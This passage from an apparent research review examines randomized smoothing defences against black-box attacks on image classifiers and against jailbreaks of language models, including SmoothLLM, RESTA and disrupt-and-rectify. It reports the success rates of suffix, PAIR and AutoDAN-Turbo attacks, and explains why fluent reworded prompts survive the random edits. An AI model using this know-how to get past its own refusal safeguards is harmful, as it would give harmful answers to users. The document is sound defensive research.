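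### Attacks that see only labels

Label-only attacks are very sensitive to noise unless they are designed to handle it. One reason is that they search along a line for the point where the label changes, and a single wrong label can send the search to the wrong place. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) tested a leading label-only attack on handwritten digits. Changing one label in 20 at random increased the median size of the perturbations the attack found from 0.006 to 0.022.

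Their own attack estimates the noise and adjusts the number of queries to match. With the same 5% of labels changed, its median perturbation stayed at 0.006, and it used about a third more queries than the original attack. Against several published randomised defences, it did as well as the original attack did against the same models without a defence. They conclude that these defences add almost no robustness against label-only attacks.

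This casts doubt on the high accuracy that Nguyen and colleagues report under label-only attacks. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, input noise raised accuracy under the SignFlip attack from 6.4% to 86.0%. But SignFlip was not designed for noisy answers, and they report tests with averaging only for score-based attacks.

### Different noise for certificates and for black-box attacks

The best settings for smoothing depend on whether the defender wants a certificate or protection from black-box attacks. In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) ran three label-only attacks on smoothed ImageNet classifiers, using 200 pictures and up to 2,000 queries for each. They compared votes over 10, 50 and 100 noisy copies. The attacks needed larger perturbations when the vote used fewer copies, because answers near the boundary were then more random.

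Heavier noise gave little extra protection. Noise with σ = 0.05 lowered clean accuracy by 3 percentage points, while σ = 0.15 lowered it by 12 without making the classifier harder to attack. Maho and colleagues also smoothed a noise-trained network with σ = 0.25. Its certified radii were larger, but it was no more robust to these attacks than the ordinary network smoothed with σ = 0.15. One of the attacks, RayS, found smaller perturbations for it than for the ordinary network without smoothing.

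A defender who wants large certified radii needs heavy noise and many copies, but light noise and few copies worked best against these attacks. The perturbations the attacks found were at least 30 times larger than the certified radii. This gap is partly because the attacks had limited information, and a white-box attacker might find much smaller perturbations.

Maho and colleagues did not try an attack designed for noisy answers, and such an attack may also remove the advantage of using few copies. Votes over few copies are more exposed to repeated attempts, because their answers vary more from one query to the next. Qin and colleagues argue, however, that the steadier answers of large votes help an attacker to estimate gradients.

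### Misleading scores without randomness

Recent defences against score-based attacks can mislead the attacker without giving random answers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that changes the scores a classifier returns but keeps its predicted label. The altered scores are a fixed function of the input, chosen so that following them leads the attacker away from the most effective direction. Averaging the answers to repeated queries, which removes random noise, therefore does not remove this bias.

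On CIFAR-10, Square Attack with 1,000 queries and an L-infinity radius of 0.05 fooled the undefended classifier on 99.38% of pictures. The rate fell to 80.52% with random noise on the input, 47.31% with random rescaling of the scores, and 30.71% with the new defence, which did not reduce clean accuracy.

Javeri and colleagues then tried two adaptive versions of Square Attack on an ImageNet classifier. The stronger version succeeded on 36.19% of images against random rescaling and 30.12% against their own defence. But the ordinary attack had already succeeded on 33.83% against their defence in the main L-infinity test, so the adaptive versions may not have been the hardest test of that defence. Its lead over random rescaling is probably smaller than the adaptive results suggest.

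A deterministic defence can also fail once an attacker understands its pattern. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) examined AAA, an earlier defence that distorts scores in regular waves. An adaptive attack lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%. Their replacement uses a less regular pattern but, as they point out, offers no protection against label-only attacks. The same is true of any defence that leaves every label unchanged, because the same inputs are still misclassified.

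The table shows which kind of randomisation helps in each situation. "One attempt" means only the answer to the final perturbed input counts, however many queries the attacker made beforehand. "Many attempts" means any wrong answer counts.

| | White-box access | Black-box access |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | Averaging helps if nearby errors are thin or scattered. A single random draw can help a little if different draws have different weaknesses. | A single random draw helps by slowing the search, but much less against attacks designed for noise. Averaging over many copies gives the attacker steadier answers, but can still remove nearby errors. |
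| Many attempts | Averaging helps if most draws are right and the vote is large or uses fixed draws. A single random draw does not help, because its errors add up. | Averaging helps under the same conditions. A single random draw slows the search, but does not help overall if it causes errors by chance. |

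## Random perturbation of prompts as a defence for language models

Researchers have also applied smoothing to chatbots to protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a language model to give a harmful answer it would normally refuse. The two classes here are refusing and complying, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

### What counts as a small change to a prompt

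A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Text has no equivalent of making a pixel one step brighter, so researchers usually measure a perturbation by the number of tokens or characters that change. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lets attackers add 20 tokens, called an adversarial suffix, to the end of a prompt. Anyone reading the prompt would notice the suffix, but it leaves the harmful request in place.

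The number of changed tokens is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Changing one word turns "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" into "How do I pick my own lock?", which is a different request. "What is the way into the house next door without a key?" shares few words with the first question but asks for much the same thing. Chen and colleagues estimated how many token changes a harmful request can always withstand without losing its harmful meaning. The average over 50 requests was 2.12.

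### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted the vote over noisy copies to prompts. The defence makes several copies of the prompt, usually no more than 20, and changes a set percentage of the characters in each. It can insert random characters, swap existing ones for random ones or overwrite a run of characters. The edits can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defence does not detect whether it contains a suffix.

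The language model answers every copy, and a judge, which can be a list of phrases or another language model, decides whether each answer is harmful. SmoothLLM takes a majority vote on these decisions and returns a randomly chosen answer from the majority. Because that answer responds to a damaged copy of the user's prompt, it may be poor even when the vote is right.

The defence relies on adversarial suffixes being brittle. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. If α is the probability that one edited copy gets a harmless answer, a vote over N copies blocks the attack with probability

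$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

In the tests on Llama 2, the average prompt was 168 characters long and ended in a suffix of 95. For a prompt of that length, if k is 5, swapping 5% of the characters disables the suffix in about half the copies, and a vote over ten copies blocks the attack 62% of the time. Swapping 10% disables it in 99% of copies, and the vote almost never fails. Swapping only 5% offers little protection if the attacker can resend the prompt, because the chance of blocking ten attempts in a row is less than 1%.

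In the original tests, a suffix attack succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, two open models. With character swaps and more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced both rates below 1%. It was less effective against PAIR, an attack that uses fluent language, and only halved its success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. The edits also made the models less capable. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna.

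Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which was no stronger than the ordinary one. They could not calculate gradients through SmoothLLM, so they attacked a substitute that smooths over tokens. The result may mean that suffixes are brittle even when an attacker prepares for random edits, or that the substitute was too different from the real defence.

Later tests on the same two models found the assumption too strict. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), the attack success rate does not fall to zero even when many characters change. The paper proposes a weaker assumption that allows the attack to survive the edits with probability ε, and its guarantee weakens as ε grows.

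### Noise that does less damage to the answers

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that character edits reduce ordinary performance too much, and instead perturbs prompts by rewording them, for example by paraphrasing or summarising. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, leave the text unchanged and add noise to its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Their defence, RESTA, runs ten noisy copies and takes a majority vote on each of the first 20 tokens of the answer. The model then finishes the answer from the original prompt without noise, because an answer that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

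The table shows their results for Vicuna-13B. Answer quality is the win rate when an AI judge compares the model's answers with a set of reference answers.

| Defence | Suffix attack success | PAIR success | Answer quality | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

RESTA blocks more attacks than SmoothLLM and preserves answer quality much better, but it still makes the model considerably worse at following precise instructions. The attack prompts came from a public collection, so nobody had adapted them to the defence.

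RESTA has no robustness certificate, however small the change. The slope limit for Gaussian smoothing requires noise in every direction, but the noise used for these results only lengthens or shortens each token's embedding. Replacing a token also changes the direction of its embedding, which the limit does not cover.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, randomly change characters or words in copies of the prompt, then correct, paraphrase or summarise each copy to turn it back into normal text. The model answers the repaired copies, and a vote over the answers decides whether to refuse. If the vote is to comply, the user gets an answer to the original prompt.

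They prove that the vote blocks an attack with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy, taken alone, leads to a refusal with probability

$$\alpha\;\ge\;\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac1\epsilon}.$$

With ten copies and ε = 5%, α has to be at least 89%. This formula is cautious, since the exact sum given above for SmoothLLM shows that 70% is enough. But α depends on the attack, and an attacker could still find a prompt whose copies mostly lead to harmful answers. The theorem therefore does not guarantee robustness to any particular number of changed tokens.

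The next table gives Lin and colleagues' results for Vicuna-7B. AutoDAN-Turbo is another attack that uses fluent language.

| Defence | Suffix attack | PAIR | PAIR adapted to the defence | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | – | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 60% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Disrupt and rectify | 0% | 20% | 22% | 38% | 36.7% |

The new defence reduces instruction-following only slightly, although processing ten copies takes 7.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for one. Adapting PAIR to the defence raised the attack's success rate by only two percentage points, but PAIR is a black-box attack, and Lin and colleagues did not test a white-box attack. Results against a few attacks can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attackers who adapted to each defence fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences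 for language models.

### High measured robustness and small guarantees

Chen and colleagues did run white-box attacks on the whole defended system, limited to a suffix of 20 tokens. They tested 50 harmful requests on three models and counted an answer as robust if it contained a standard refusal phrase. With four deterministic defences, including a filter for unusual text, robustness was 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and defence and 2% in the other.

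Randomised defences scored far higher. SmoothLLM's robustness was between 62% and 68%. Two other defences randomly masked or replaced about a quarter of the tokens and used a text diffusion model to repair the prompt. They scored between 80% and 88%.

Chen and colleagues think that these high figures reflect gradient masking. They argue that 20 extra tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so it should be easy to mislead a safety detector, a model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. This argument is not conclusive, because a detector is right to label a request safe if it really has become harmless. The experiment also measured the chatbot's refusals rather than a detector's labels.

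Their other results are consistent with masking but do not prove it. When the attacker did not know about the defence, Vicuna's robustness was 98% with the deterministic filter and 92% with random token replacement. Under the white-box attack, it fell to 0% with the filter but only to 82% with random replacement. Either the random edits disable most suffixes, or they prevent the attack from finding the ones that work. Fixing the random draws would help to show how much of this robustness depends on hiding them from the attacker. Doing so removed much of the measured robustness of diffusion purification for images.

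A certificate would give a lower limit on the true figure. Suppose a defence masks each token with probability β and an attacker has replaced d tokens. A masked copy shows no trace of the attack only if all d replacements are hidden, which happens with probability β^d. A detector's average score over masked copies can therefore fall by as much as

$$1-\beta^{d}.$$

With a masking rate of β = 0.25, changing one token can lower the average by up to 75 percentage points, so even a unanimous vote could lose its majority. For images, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 limits the effect of an L2 change of 0.25 to 20 points. The guarantee is much weaker for text because a changed token is fully visible whenever it isn't masked, while the noisy copies of two similar images largely overlap.

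Chen and colleagues get round this with a very low threshold. Their smoothed detector treats a prompt as harmful if its average score is at least 4.6 in 100,000. If it flags every masked copy, the guarantee holds for up to seven changed tokens at β = 0.25, or four at β = 0.1.

Chen and colleagues estimated each prompt's score from a million noisy copies. With random replacement at a rate of 0.1 across the whole prompt, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. A detector based on Llama 3 reached 6.41 tokens at a rate of 0.25, but only for changes after the first ten tokens of a padded prompt. These radii depend heavily on a low threshold. Raising it to 0.1 reduced the average radius to zero in a set of whole-prompt tests. A low threshold also risks flagging harmless prompts, and they chose theirs using harmless examples without measuring the false-alarm rate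 on a separate set.

More noise increases the radius but leaves less of the original prompt for the detector to use. In the tests that protected the first ten tokens, replacing half the other tokens raised the average radius to 11.47. Replacing all of them made it infinite, because the detector's output then didn't depend on any token the attacker could change.

The certificates do not show whether the white-box attacks missed errors. They apply to a detector, cover substitutions but not added or deleted tokens, and on average extend to only a third of the 20 tokens the attacker could use. They are consistent with a true robustness at 20 tokens that is close to zero or close to the measured figures.

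Other certificates for text have similar limits. *CluCERT* (2025) uses masking and synonyms, and covers changes to a few words. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) also measures changes by the number of tokens altered, and assumes that the attacker cannot alter the tokens that give the prompt its structure. Computation is another obstacle. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which certifies models against changes to images but not text, notes that ordinary smoothing needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, too many for large models.

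### When the attack is in the meaning

Voting removes brittle errors, and this part of the image argument carries over best to prompts. A suffix that stops working when a few characters change is like a thin pocket of errors around an image, because most noisy copies fall outside it. The argument fails for reworded attacks, since rewording can change every token but keep the meaning, which puts the new prompt far outside any certificate that counts tokens. Random edits also leave the meaning of a fluent prompt largely intact, so if the original gets a harmful answer, most of its copies may too.

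Noise can make a model easier to attack. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Vicuna resisted a ready-made attack in ordinary language 66% of the time without a defence, but only 16% with random token replacement. That attack was not limited to 20 tokens, so the result does not show how effective the best suffix within that limit could be.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, not adapted to any defence, on six open models. The average attack success rate was 13.33% without a defence, 15.17% with SmoothLLM and 16.00% with semantic smoothing. Four of the models refused every prompt without a defence, so most of the evidence comes from Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

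SmoothLLM raised the attack's success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38% and lowered it on Granite from 56% to 49%. The drop on Granite could be chance. The rise on Phi-4 is less likely to be, although it was the largest of 30 comparisons. A third method, which masks words and asks the model to fill the gaps before voting, halved the success rate on Granite to 28% but raised it on Phi-4 to 36%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that filling the gaps in a fluent prompt tends to restore the attack, since the remaining words largely determine the missing ones.
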